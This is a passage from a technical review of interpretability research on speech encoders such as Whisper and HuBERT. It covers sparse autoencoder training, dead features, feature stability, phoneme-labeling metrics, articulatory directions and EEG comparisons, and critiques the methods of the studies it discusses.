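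Reid describes the missing words as "hot questions", but "answer" is missing too. The three words have five syllables, which is a lot for half a second of speech, so the edit probably removed more words than the replaced stretch contained. The decoder may have received the end of "questions" without its beginning and output nothing for it.

The test shows that the decoder reads each word from a short stretch of encoder output. Supporting this, *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) reports that some of the decoder's attention heads in Whisper medium follow the position of the current word. When the decoder spelled words out letter by letter, the best heads located the ends of words to within 100 milliseconds with F1 scores (which penalize both missed and false boundaries) between 83 and 96.

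The encoder's vectors could still contain information from elsewhere in the clip, because Reid made the replacement after the encoder had processed the complete clip. Frame 180, for example, could contain a good deal about "questions" that the decoder didn't use. Replacing half a second of the audio itself with silence, then checking whether the vectors on either side change, would test this.

The information about a word also isn't tied to any single frame. In *Stride-k Subsampling*, Cho, Choi and Kim (2026) discarded encoder outputs at regular intervals without retraining the model. When they removed every second output, Whisper large's word error rate on clean readings was 4.30%, compared with 4.31% before. Removing three out of every four raised it to 5.47%, and raised Whisper tiny's from 8.86% to 16.57%. They also compared outputs at different distances and found that similarity fell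 over the first two steps, or 40 milliseconds, then stayed roughly level up to 100 milliseconds, the furthest they measured. Whisper can thus recognize a word after losing most of its frames if the remaining ones are evenly spaced, but not after losing one continuous stretch.

### Word meanings in the encoder

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Transcription* that the vectors in Whisper large-v3's encoder carry some information about what words mean, which they should not if the encoder only analyzed brief sounds. The researchers generated synthetic speech for single terms from 11 categories, such as animals, tools, countries and clothing, with 50 terms in each. They averaged the encoder's activations over time and trained linear probes to tell two categories apart. The probes already performed well on several pairs in layers 18 to 21 of 32. In the last layer, they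 were right 85.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

The number of category pairs in this experiment is unclear, because the main text gives 66 and the appendix gives 47, while 11 categories make 55 pairs. The scores for single pairs, such as 93.3% and 96.7%, are consistent with a test set of about 30 terms, where each term changes the score by more than three percentage points.

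Sound could also account for part of the result. Country names often end in "-ia" or "-land", and countries were the easiest category, averaging 91.2%. But academic subjects also share endings, such as "-ology", and averaged only 73.0%. Testing the probes on invented words with country-like endings would show how much they rely on sound.

Even if the probes detect meaning, they don't contradict Reid's finding. Each recording held a single term, so an encoder that combined information over about a second could recognize the whole word and therefore its category. Because the frames were averaged, we also can't tell which ones held the information. If the average included the padding, most of its frames were silent, and the probes may have relied partly on information about the word that reached those frames through attention.

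A second experiment by Glazer and colleagues used whole sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like an expected one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of 700 cases. In 130 of those 153, mixing activations from white noise into parts of the encoder made Whisper write the spoken word instead. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder itself favors words that fit the context. But they tried many components, and "lice" and "rice" sound so similar that almost any disturbance might change which one Whisper writes. Ruling this out would require checking how often the same disturbances turn a correct "rice" into "lice".

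### Locating a feature in time

Even when most attention is local, a vector can depend on distant sound, because each layer extends the reach of the previous one. If every head could reach only 10 positions, Whisper tiny's four blocks would still span 0.8 seconds on each side, and the 32 blocks of Whisper large would span 6.4 seconds. The few heads that attend to distant positions can cover such distances in one layer. Later audio can also change the input to the first frame without any attention, because Whisper normalizes the spectrogram over the whole recording, as *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) points out.

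The sound at a phoneme neuron's peak activation is still the best first guess at what the neuron detects, since nearby audio probably has the most influence. This guess is less reliable for features in deep layers and features active in silence. A feature's activation in a silent frame may depend on speech that ended many seconds earlier, which matters for features that seem to mark the start or end of speech. Reid searched clips only two seconds long, so her labels could not have revealed a dependence on more distant audio.

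The truncation method that Meng and colleagues used on HuBERT would also work for single features. A researcher could keep a short window of audio around the feature's peak activation, silence the rest, and widen the window until the activation returned to its original value. A neuron for "m" should need perhaps a tenth of a second on each side, and one for "said" should need about the length of the word.

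Switching a feature off only at the frame where it peaks may leave the transcript unchanged even if Whisper relies on that feature, because neighboring frames carry much of the same information. The edit has to cover all the frames on which the feature is active.

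## Training sparse autoencoders on every layer of Whisper and HuBERT

Reid and Sadov could examine the same fifty neurons and compare labels because neurons are part of the model. Sparse features come from a trained SAE and depend on its training audio, dictionary size and random initialization, so a second SAE may not find the same ones. This is worth checking before studying what a feature responds to.

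Aparin and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the output of every encoder layer. The SAEs they released cover five models with 112 layers in total. Most of their analysis concerns HuBERT base and Whisper small.

### From recordings to shuffled frames

The training audio came from 14 public datasets. One of them, LibriHeavy, has 50,000 hours of speech, about 90% of the total, so drawing recordings at random would have trained the SAEs on little else. Aparin and colleagues therefore gave each dataset a weight, from 0.1 for LibriHeavy to 6 for a small collection of emotional speech. The training program picked a dataset with a probability proportional to its weight times its number of recordings, then picked recordings from it at random. About 40% of the resulting frames came from speech, 45% from music and 15% from other sounds. The program also mixed noise into 5% of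 the audio and music into 2.5%.

The encoder turned each recording into frame vectors, which went into a buffer that held 250,000 vectors, or about 83 minutes of audio. Each training batch was 2,500 vectors from random positions in the buffer. Without this shuffling, a batch could be 50 consecutive seconds of one recording, and the SAE would adjust to one voice or song at a time.

The program scaled every vector to length 1 before passing it to the SAE. Squared error grows with the square of the vector's length, so without scaling the SAE would mostly learn to reconstruct the longest vectors. Scaling also makes the errors comparable between layers.

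Training took 200,000 steps with one batch each:

200,000 × 2,500 frames = 500 million frames

500 million × 0.02 seconds = 10 million seconds ≈ 2,800 hours

On average, 50 of the dictionary's 6,144 features are active on a frame, or 0.8%.

### Choosing which features stay active

SAEs differ mainly in how they keep most activations at zero. The penalty on total activation, called the L1 penalty, has a side effect. Suppose that a frame contains a single feature with strength 1, and the SAE gives it the activation a. The loss is then

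(1 − a)² + λa

which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE reports 0.9 instead of 1. The penalty makes the activation too small even when the SAE has found exactly the right feature.

The alternatives limit the active features directly. TopK keeps the k largest activations on each frame and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK pools the activations of all the frames in a batch and keeps the largest ones overall, k times the number of frames, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and keeps whatever exceeds it. Here is what they would do with two frames and four features, if k = 2 and all the JumpReLU thresholds were 0.5:

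| | Frame A | Frame B |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK | 0.9, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK uses as many features for a frame of silence as for a frame of two people talking over music. BatchTopK can use fewer for the silence and more for the speech and music. Aparin and colleagues tried TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and chose BatchTopK because it did slightly better on both reconstruction and sparsity.

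With BatchTopK, whether a feature counts as active on a frame depends on the other frames in the batch, so the same sound could get different features in different batches. The usual solution is to switch after training to a fixed threshold estimated during training. The code that Aparin and colleagues published does this by default, and according to its notes, the number of active features varies by clip and layer. In their later paper on hallucinations, they describe the same SAEs as having exactly 50 active features per frame, but 50 is an average.

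### Dictionary size and dead features

Some earlier SAEs for Whisper were much smaller. When Sadov repeated Reid's SAE training on Whisper tiny, he used a dictionary of 200 features for vectors with 384 coordinates. A dictionary smaller than the vector can't separate features that share dimensions, and many of his features responded to several similar phonemes.

A larger dictionary doesn't help if too many of its features are active at once. *Analysis of Whisper Tiny using Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE on the last layer with 1,152 features, three times the number of coordinates in its input. Its L1 penalty left only 48% of the activations at zero, so about 600 features were active at a time, more than the 384 coordinates in the original vector. AudioSAE represents a vector twice as wide with about 50 active features.

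Sadov also had trouble getting L1 training to finish. When he trained SAEs on Whisper's activations for sound effects, every L1 run eventually collapsed into NaNs ("not a number" values, which result from failed calculations), while the TopK runs converged. He did manage to train an L1 SAE with more than 36,000 features on Whisper large-v3. L1 usually gave a lower reconstruction error than TopK, but the comparison isn't very informative unless both SAEs have the same number of active features, because using more of them makes reconstruction easier.

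Sadov's TopK SAE for Whisper tiny instead had many dead features, and typing random feature numbers into his search tool often turned up nothing. A dead feature has trouble recovering because training adjusts a feature's input weights only when it is active. Sadov had used a common remedy, an auxiliary loss. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) explains that this loss gives dead features a training signal by making them reconstruct what the live features failed to reconstruct.

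There is a possible reason why the remedy failed. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many dead features to the average activation vector μ. A feature's value before selection is the dot product of its input weights w with the activation vector x, and this splits into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

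The first part is the same for every input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. If a feature's initial weight on that coordinate is −0.01, the coordinate contributes about −10 on every input, and the feature never activates. If the weight is +0.01, the feature activates on every input.

Simon and colleagues measure how severe this is with γ, the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 test inputs, the expected share of features that never rise above zero at the start of training is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the same bell-curve probability as in GELU. At γ = 1 the share is practically zero. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, it is 39%, and TopK selection eliminates many more. The auxiliary loss helps features that narrowly miss selection, but does little for those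 stuck below zero. Subtracting the average vector from every activation before training prevented nearly all the dead features that this offset caused.

They tested language, vision, protein and genomic models, but no audio encoders. Calculating γ for each layer of Whisper would show whether γ explains Sadov's dead features, and would take little more than one pass over a few hours of audio. The dead features could also have other causes, and Sadov did not search widely for good training settings.

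Dead features were also one reason Aparin and colleagues kept their dictionary at eight times the encoder's width. They compared it with a dictionary 32 times the encoder's width (24,576 features for these models) at several values of k from 25 to 200. The larger dictionary had more live features in total, but a smaller share of its features were alive, and reconstruction hardly improved. With few active features per frame, the smaller dictionary was slightly better for HuBERT. They judged that 8× with k = 50 gave the best balance of accuracy, sparsity and memory. They used no auxiliary loss, and report only that the number of live features was always at least twice the encoder's width, or 1,536 of the 6,144 features in the smaller dictionary.

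This result is hard to judge because researchers define "dead" differently. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports no dead features in a TopK SAE with 4,096 features, of which 32 are active at a time. It counts a feature as dead after a million positions without activity, while *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features* uses a threshold of 5,000 training steps. With a short threshold, a feature for a rare sound such as sneezing could be counted as dead only because the sound hadn't occurred recently.

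### One vector per recording

In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, Mariotte and colleagues (2025) instead averaged each recording's activations over time and trained the SAE on the averages. They studied HuBERT, WavLM, AST and the music model MERT, using ten hours of singing by 20 professionals. Their TopK SAEs expanded 768 coordinates to 2,048 features. They averaged because they weren't trying to explain how the representations change over time. Their task was to assign each recording a single label for its singing technique, such as vibrato or trill.

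The sparse features kept the information needed for this task. For AST, a linear probe on them was about as accurate as one on the original activations until 99% of the features were inactive, leaving only 20 active.

For most other questions, averaging discards too much. Ten hours of audio contain 1.8 million frames at HuBERT's rate, but the SAE receives only one vector per recording. A consonant that lasts five frames in a ten-second recording has only 1% of the weight in the average. It also can't be located in time, since reversing the frames would leave the average unchanged.

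Averaging also undermines an SAE's assumption that only a few features are present at once. This may hold for a single frame, but a sentence contains most of the phonemes of English. In the earlier example, three feature directions share two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another. If each feature is present for a third of a recording, the SAE could recover all three frame by frame, but it could not recover any of them from the recording's average, which is (0, 0).

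Frames can be combined after the SAE instead of before it. Aparin and colleagues trained on single frames, and when they needed one value per feature for a whole recording, they took the feature's highest activation, so a brief cough counts as much as a long one.

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) switched from averaged vectors to one vector per frame between two studies of codecs, which are networks that compress audio and rebuild it. Their first study classified accents, using the averages. In the second they wanted to edit features and listen to the result, and a codec needs a separate vector for each frame to rebuild the sound.

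### What the reconstruction costs

Aparin and colleagues tested whether their SAEs keep what Whisper needs by replacing the activations in one layer of Whisper small with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. They describe this layer as the last one in the main text but as the eighth in an appendix. With about 50 active features per frame, the reconstruction raised the word error rate on clean audiobook readings only slightly, from 5.1% to 5.2%.

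Clean English readings are an easy test, since the SAE had trained on recordings of the same kind. In their later work on hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues inserted the SAEs into two sizes of Whisper and transcribed more varied speech. These are the error rates without any editing of features, averaged over the layers where they inserted an SAE:

| Test recordings | Small, original | Small, with SAE | Large-v3, original | Large-v3, with SAE |
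|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean (WER) | 3.50% | 3.67% | 2.11% | 6.55% |
| LibriSpeech, harder (WER) | 10.28% | 8.94% | 4.02% | 10.06% |
| FLEURS, English (WER) | 9.60% | 8.81% | 5.75% | 11.55% |
| FLEURS, Chinese (CER) | 21.96% | 30.43% | 9.29% | 19.09% |
| AISHELL-1, Chinese (CER) | 26.98% | 36.04% | 10.54% | 21.05% |

For Whisper small, the SAE adds almost no errors in English and reduces them on two of the three English sets. Errors in Chinese rise by about a third or more. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the SAEs' dictionaries lack features needed for Chinese because the SAEs were not trained on Chinese speech.

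For large-v3, the error rate on clean English triples, to an average of 6.55% across layers. A few bad layers probably cause most of the increase. When the researchers edited features, the error rate on the same recordings was only 2.27% at layer 26 and 2.38% at layer 32, even though those runs also included the SAE. Some other layers must therefore do far worse than the average. Anyone using the large-v3 SAEs should first check the reconstruction at the chosen layer.

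Speech transcripts also can't show how inserting an SAE changes the model's handling of other sounds. On WHAM, a collection of background noise from public places, merely inserting the SAE into Whisper small reduced the share of clips with a no-speech probability below 0.5 from 51% to 36%. Aparin and colleagues have no explanation for the drop.

### Whether a second run finds the same features

An SAE starts from random weights, and two SAEs trained on the same activations may arrive at different dictionaries. Aparin and colleagues report that more than half of the features recur when training starts from a different random seed. To measure this, they listed the frames on which each feature is active and compared the lists. The overlap between two features is their intersection over union (IoU):

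IoU = frames where both are active / frames where at least one is active

If one feature is active on frames 10 to 13 and another on frames 11 to 14, they share three of the five frames on which either is active, so the IoU is 0.6. A feature counts as recurring if some feature in the other dictionary has an IoU above 0.5 with it. This would rarely happen by chance, since two unrelated features that are each active on 0.8% of frames would have an IoU of about 0.004.

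The researchers did this for five layers of HuBERT, using 500 recordings from each of three datasets. The table gives the number of features, out of 6,144, that recurred in the second SAE:

| Recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (LibriSpeech) | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
| Sound effects (FSD50K) | 447 (7%) | 1,395 (23%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,725 (44%) | 1,826 (30%) |
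| Music (MTG-Jamendo) | 363 (6%) | 1,517 (25%) | 2,537 (41%) | 3,390 (55%) | 2,267 (37%) |

Only three of the 15 results exceed 50%: layers 10 and 12 on speech, and layer 10 on music. So the claim holds for HuBERT's late layers on speech. In layer 1, more than 90% of features have no counterpart.

These percentages may be too low, because they include features that are dead or silent on the chosen recordings. A feature for guitars can't match anything on audiobooks, even if training finds it reliably. But layer 1's percentage would probably still be low without those features. Even if only 1,536 of its features were alive, which is the minimum for the dictionary, 419 would be 27% of them.

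Incomplete training could explain part of the instability. Aparin and colleagues compared each finished HuBERT SAE with a copy saved halfway through the same run, at step 100,000. On speech, 82% of the features in layer 10 had a match in the earlier copy, but only 25% in layer 1. The layer 1 features were still changing a great deal in the second half of training, so a longer run might make them more stable. Alternatively, early layers may hold smoothly varying spectral information, which an SAE could divide up in many equally good ways. A longer run with two seeds would help separate these explanations.

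There is no comparison between seeds for Whisper, so the only evidence of stability is the comparison with the halfway copy. On speech, this gives 21%, 32%, 26%, 61% and 76% for the same five layers. This is an easier test, since both copies come from the same starting weights. In HuBERT, the halfway copy matched more features than the second seed did in all 15 cases. If Whisper behaves the same way, fewer than a third of its features would recur across seeds in layers 1, 4 and 7. More than half might recur in layer 12, but checking this would require training a second SAE, and the published code doesn't include the training program.

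The same measure can find duplicates, which are features that overlap this much with another feature in their own dictionary. On speech, HuBERT has between 27 and 352 duplicates per layer, at most 6% of the dictionary. Whisper has 230 in layer 12, but between 755 and 793 in layers 1, 4 and 7, about 13%. On music, the count for layer 1 rises to 1,368, or 22%. Duplicates waste space in the dictionary and can inflate the stability scores, because two near-identical features can both match the same feature in the other SAE.

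### Features shared between encoders

HuBERT's frames line up with Whisper's, so Aparin and colleagues could compare the two encoders' features directly, and they found hardly any matches. On speech, the number of HuBERT features with a counterpart in the same layer of Whisper was 50, 95, 65, 125 and 180 in the five layers. The highest count, 180 in layer 12, is only 3% of the dictionary. In that layer, 13 features matched on sound effects and 6 on music.

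They attribute this to differences in what the encoders trained on and what they had to predict. That is plausible, but the measure is also very sensitive to timing. Suppose both encoders have a feature for the same short consonant, active for three frames, and Whisper's begins one frame later. The features overlap on two frames out of four, so the IoU is exactly 0.5 and they don't count as a match, although they detect the same sound 20 milliseconds apart. The comparison also pairs layers by number, and layer 7 of one encoder may function like layer 9 of the other. Allowing a shift of a frame or two, and comparing every layer with every other, would show how much of the gap is real. The result rules out features that coincide frame by frame, but the two encoders could still detect many of the same sounds.

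Aparin and colleagues also trained an SAE on the last encoder layer of EnCodec, an audio codec. It ended with about as many live features as the layer has coordinates, even though the dictionary had room for more. They concluded that the representation was not sparse enough to be useful and stopped working with EnCodec.

This may be due to EnCodec itself or to their settings. Wang and colleagues later trained a TopK SAE with 1,280 features, 13 of them active per frame, on EnCodec's vectors, which have only 128 coordinates. They used the vectors after the codec had rounded them to its stored codes, a slightly different point in the network. Editing selected features shifted a classifier's prediction of the speaker's gender, so the SAE had captured something about the voice. But the shift from male to female was weaker for EnCodec than for three of the other four codecs. Wang and colleagues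 had warned that features may be more entangled when an encoder packs its information into fewer dimensions.

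## Phonemes in the sparse features of HuBERT and Whisper

A feature that recurs in two dictionaries may still be uninterpretable. Phonemes are a convenient meaning to test for because annotated recordings show which phoneme the speaker is producing in each frame.

### The most variable features in HuBERT

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained an SAE on the last MLP of a 24-layer HuBERT. The TIMIT training recordings gave 762,438 frames, a little over four hours of audio. Each frame's vector has 1,024 coordinates, the width of the residual stream, so the SAE was trained on the MLP's outputs rather than its 4,096 neurons. The dictionary also has 4,096 features. Parra trained three versions with different L1 penalties, aiming for about 3% of features (roughly 120) to be active at a time, and chose between them partly by how good their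 features looked.

The study used a copy of HuBERT that had already been fine-tuned to transcribe English, although it presents the model as self-supervised. The model's phonetic features may therefore come partly from training on transcripts.

Parra examined the ten features whose activations varied most, marking the frames on which each exceeded its own 99th percentile. The marks came in short bursts, which Parra compares to the spikes of biological neurons. Much of this pattern results from the threshold. No feature can exceed its 99th percentile on more than 1% of frames, so the marks are rare, and neighboring frames of speech are similar, so the marks would tend to cluster whatever the feature responded to.

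The average activation for each class of speech sound is better evidence. Four of the ten features were most selective for affricates, which in English are "ch" and "j". Others were more active on stops, such as "p" and "t", than on vowels, and three were active on every class. Parra concludes that the features are only partly monosemantic. Averages over whole classes can't show whether a feature responds to "ch" alone or to both affricates.

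Choosing features by variance also favors broad ones. If a feature has strength s when active and is active on a share p of frames, its variance is

s² p(1 − p)

At equal strength, a feature active on half of all frames has about 25 times the variance of one active on 1% of them. Most phonemes take up only a few percent of speech, so a feature that responds to only one phoneme would rarely rank in the top ten. The four affricate features must either respond very strongly to affricates or respond to other sounds as well. The remaining 4,086 features could include many that are more specific.

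### Sounds and words in Sadov's dictionaries

Sadov looked for phonemes in Whisper by listening to the top-activating clips of individual sparse features. These are the speech sounds he lists:

| Dictionary | Sounds that activate individual features |
|---|---|
| Whisper tiny, 200 features | "m", "ch/sh", "i", "th" |
| Whisper tiny, TopK | "w", "m", "r", "p/b", "a" |
| Whisper large-v3 | "t/d", "s", "you", "I" |

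The entries for Whisper tiny resemble the labels Reid gave its neurons, and "m" appears in both of the model's dictionaries. Sadov doesn't report how many features he tried, so the list shows that phoneme-like features exist but not how common they are.

The entries "you" and "I" may be whole words, which would fit the evidence that Whisper large-v3's encoder carries information about words. They could also be sounds that occur inside other words, as "you" does in "music" and "I" does in "time". Both words are very common, so they could dominate the top clips even if the features responded to the sounds wherever they occurred. Testing whether the features respond to "music" and "time" would help to tell whether they detect words or sounds.

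A feature in the smallest dictionary does not correspond to any phoneme. It was active at word boundaries, even where the speaker left no silence. The feature may encode where words end, or it may respond to how speakers pronounce the edges of words.

### Scoring features against a phonetic alignment

Aparin and colleagues assigned phonemes to sparse features by counting instead of listening. They ran 1,000 clips of audiobook readings from LibriTTS through a forced aligner, which matches a transcript to the audio and marks when each phoneme occurs. They labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present on more than half of the frames where the feature was active. On a test set of 1,000 LibriTTS clips, the last layers of Whisper small and HuBERT base scored 0.92 and 0.89, respectively.

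The figures of 92% and 89% come from a scoring rule much more generous than ordinary accuracy. A frame counts as correct if at least one of its roughly 50 active features has the right label. For example, if the speaker is saying "m" and the active features have the labels "m", "n", "b" and "a", the frame is correct, and the three wrong labels don't lower the score.

The effect depends on how many of the active features have labels, which Aparin and colleagues don't report. Suppose that n of them do, and that each label is a random choice from 40 phonemes. The expected score is

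1 − (39/40)ⁿ

which is 12% for n = 5 and 72% for n = 50. The real labels are better than random, because each had to be right on more than half of the feature's active frames. But even if every label were right only half the time, four labeled features that made their errors independently would include at least one correct label on 94% of frames. A score of 0.92 is therefore compatible with features that are wrong almost half the time.

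A suitable baseline would keep the features, labels and activations but compare each frame with the phoneme from another, randomly chosen moment. If the active features typically have labels for only three or four different phonemes, this baseline score will be low and 0.92 will be impressive, but if they have labels for 30, it will be high and 0.92 will mean little. Aparin and colleagues give no baseline.

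An encoder with random weights would provide a second comparison. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) attributes some of HuBERT's success at classifying speech sounds to its high-dimensional architecture, which an untrained network also has.

The rule also hides errors of timing. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo et al., 2026) found that a single frame in HuBERT or WavLM carries information about the previous and next speech sounds as well as the current one. If the SAE has features for these neighbors, a frame near the middle of "map" could activate features labeled "m", "a" and "p" together, and the frame would count as correct wherever the aligner put the boundaries. Some of the "wrong" labels may therefore accurately describe a neighboring sound.

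*Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations* (Peng, Chen and Hain, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which recognizers are trained to turn sparse features into a single sequence of phones, or individual speech sounds. Every wrong, missing or extra phone counts as an error. With a dictionary of 4,608 features for WavLM base, the error rate was 6.50% when 32 features were active per frame, 5.19% with 64 and 4.67% with 256. The dictionary therefore preserves phonetic information well, but because the recognizers use the whole feature vector, their accuracy doesn't show that any one feature stands for a phone. The improvement beyond 32 active features suggests that the information is spread over many features, although using more features also makes the reconstruction more accurate in general.

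### Deleting features until a vowel disappears

Aparin and colleagues measured this spread directly for vowels. They ranked the features by how well each one distinguished a chosen vowel from the others, then deleted them one by one, starting with the best. After each deletion, they trained a new classifier on the remaining features and tested whether it could still recognize the vowel. Retraining is essential because the original classifier would fail once it lost the few features it relied on, even if hundreds of others carried the same information.

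They ranked features by the Fisher score, which for two classes is commonly written as

F = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (σ₁² + σ₀²)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the feature's average values for the chosen vowel and for the others, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances within each group. A feature scores highly if the averages are far apart and the values within each group vary little.

The test used the vowels A, E, I, O and U from recordings of five people saying the names of English letters. In HuBERT's last layer, deleting the top 1,152 features for "A", 19% of the dictionary, made that vowel almost unrecognizable. The other vowels remained recognizable, with Matthews correlation coefficients above 0.75 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), until more than 27% of the features were deleted.

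Some of the information about "A" is therefore separate from the information about other vowels, but the separation is much weaker than it would be if each of the five vowels had exactly one feature. In that case, deleting all five features would always stop a new classifier from recognizing "A", whereas the real dictionary required more than 1,000 deletions. Deleting only the "A" feature would not be enough, because the classifier could still recognize "A" as the vowel for which none of the other four features is active.

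A feature for "E" is evidence that a recording is not "A", so it can rank high on the list for "A" and be deleted. The method therefore does some damage to the other vowels, and the gap between 19% and 27% may understate how separate the vowels are.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting with no features and adding the best ones first. One or two were enough to recognize a vowel accurately. This is consistent with the deletion test if HuBERT represents the vowels redundantly, with a few excellent detectors and hundreds of weaker ones that can replace them. But one or two of HuBERT's original coordinates were also enough, so the SAE wasn't needed to find a good vowel detector for this small task.

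The figure of 1,152 depends on the classifier. With standard regularization, which discourages large weights, deleting between 160 and 400 features was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the higher figure because regularization can stop a classifier from using information that is still there. But they acknowledge that their unregularized classifiers were numerically unstable because they had more features than training recordings. The number of features that carry "A" is therefore uncertain, though it was in the hundreds or more with both classifiers.

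The letter names aren't ideal stand-ins for phonemes, either. The name of "A" glides from one vowel towards another, and the name of "U" begins with the consonant "y". The same five speakers appear in the training and test sets, so a classifier can use features that reflect how one person says a letter. A test on vowels inside ordinary words, with new speakers, would give a better estimate.

For comparison, Aparin and colleagues cite earlier work on text models in which deleting tens of features was enough to remove a concept such as gender or occupation. They attribute the difference to greater redundancy in audio models and to how phonetic information is distributed. The difference may be real, but the counts can be compared only if they come from similar tests. It is much harder to make a classifier fail when it is retrained after every deletion than to keep some knowledge from showing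 in a model's output. Running the same deletion test on a text model and an audio model would show how much of the gap remains.

### Phonemes or articulatory features

Sadov's "p/b" and "t/d" features may respond to place and manner of articulation regardless of voicing. The "t/d" feature may instead respond to the single sound that many Americans use for both letters between vowels, as in "writer" and "rider". Its top clips would then include both spellings.

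Recent work on self-supervised encoders gives stronger evidence for articulatory features, although it studies directions computed from labeled speech rather than SAE features. In *[b] = [d] − [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference between "d" and "t" is also the difference between "b" and "p". If the encoder has a direction for voicing, then

r(b) ≈ r(p) + r(d) − r(t)

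where r is the encoder's vector for a sound, averaged over its frames. They tested hundreds of such analogies, covering 19 features such as voicing, nasality and lip rounding. An analogy succeeded if the predicted vector for "b" was more similar to real examples of "b" than other sounds were on average, but less similar than two real examples of "b" were to each other. The success rates for the large versions of three encoders, and for two simple descriptions of the spectrum, were:

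| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs (a compact summary of the spectrum) | 19% | 19% |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

All three encoders were trained only on English, and 68% of the analogies in the other languages included a sound that English lacks. WavLM's voicing or rounding direction is therefore more than a by-product of learning a list of English phonemes. HuBERT's results depend much more on the language than WavLM's do.

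This test is fairly easy to pass, because the vector for "p" may already be closer to "b" than an average speech sound is, before anyone adds the voicing difference. In a second, more convincing experiment, Choi and colleagues added different amounts of a direction to WavLM's vectors and converted the result back into sound. For all eight directions they tried, acoustic measurements changed gradually and in the way phonetics predicts. For example, adding the rounding direction to the vowel "ee" lowered its resonances, as rounding the lips does, although English has no rounded "ee". They used only one program to produce the sound, which may have influenced the results.

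These directions are also enough to identify speech sounds. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, measured how strongly each WavLM frame points along each articulatory direction, then chose the phone whose textbook description matched best. They needed less than a minute of phonetically transcribed speech to find the directions, and the method can output phones that don't occur in that speech. For example, it can recognize "zh" from a list of its articulatory features, without the examples of "zh" that a network trained to recognize it as a separate category would need.

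Even if the encoder builds phonemes from articulatory parts, an SAE with a large enough dictionary may learn a separate feature for each phoneme. Suppose the encoder represents "b" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for closing the lips and one for voicing. An SAE can reconstruct this vector perfectly with two features, each with activation 1, for a total of 2, or with a single "b" feature that points along the diagonal, with activation √2, or about 1.41. An L1 penalty favors the single feature, and so does a limit on the number of active features. A phoneme-like sparse feature is therefore weak evidence that the encoder represents the phoneme as a unit.

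The labeling rule that Aparin and colleagues used would also miss most articulatory features. A feature that detects closed lips, for example, might be active equally often on "p", "b" and "m". No phoneme would account for more than half of the frames where it is active, so it would get no label and could not contribute to the score. Repeating the test with labels such as "nasal" or "voiced" would show how many features the rule left out.

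Another test could compare how individual sparse features respond to "pin", "spin" and "bin". The "p" in "spin" lacks the puff of air in "pin" and sounds closer to the "b" in "bin". A feature that follows phonemes should respond alike to "spin" and "pin", while one that follows sound should group "spin" with "bin". According to *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, the early layers of HuBERT contain enough information for both groupings.

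### Correlation with listeners' brain activity

Aparin and colleagues also compared sparse features with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used existing recordings from 19 people, with 15 minutes of audiobook listening from each. They modeled the signal r at one electrode, near the top of the back of the head, as a response to a feature's recent activations s:

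r(t) = Σ_τ w(τ) s(t − τ) + ε(t)

The weight w(τ) measures how strongly the signal follows the feature after a delay of τ, and ε is the part of the signal that the feature does not explain. The researchers tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from HuBERT and 1,000 from Whisper, all active at least once a second on average. They used six minutes of data to find the delays with the largest positive and negative weights for each feature, and the other nine minutes to test those weights. After they corrected for the large number of tests, about 1.5% of the HuBERT features and 1% of the Whisper features had a significant correlation.

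The correction makes it unlikely that chance produced most of the correlations, but loudness could explain them. Many of these features respond to particular vowels, which are usually the loudest parts of speech, and brain activity follows changes in loudness. A vowel feature could therefore correlate with the EEG even if the brain has nothing resembling that feature. To rule this out, the model would have to predict new data better with the feature, loudness and spectrum of the audio than with the loudness and spectrum alone.

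## Speaker gender and identity in neurons and sparse features

The same vowel sounds different in every voice because women's voices are higher than men's on average and each speaker's throat and mouth strengthen slightly different frequencies. The same words should produce the same transcript whoever says them, so a speech recognizer's encoder could discard these differences or keep them without affecting the text.

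Most research on this question uses gender, because many speech datasets record it for each speaker. The labels are nearly always binary.

### Property neurons in MelHuBERT

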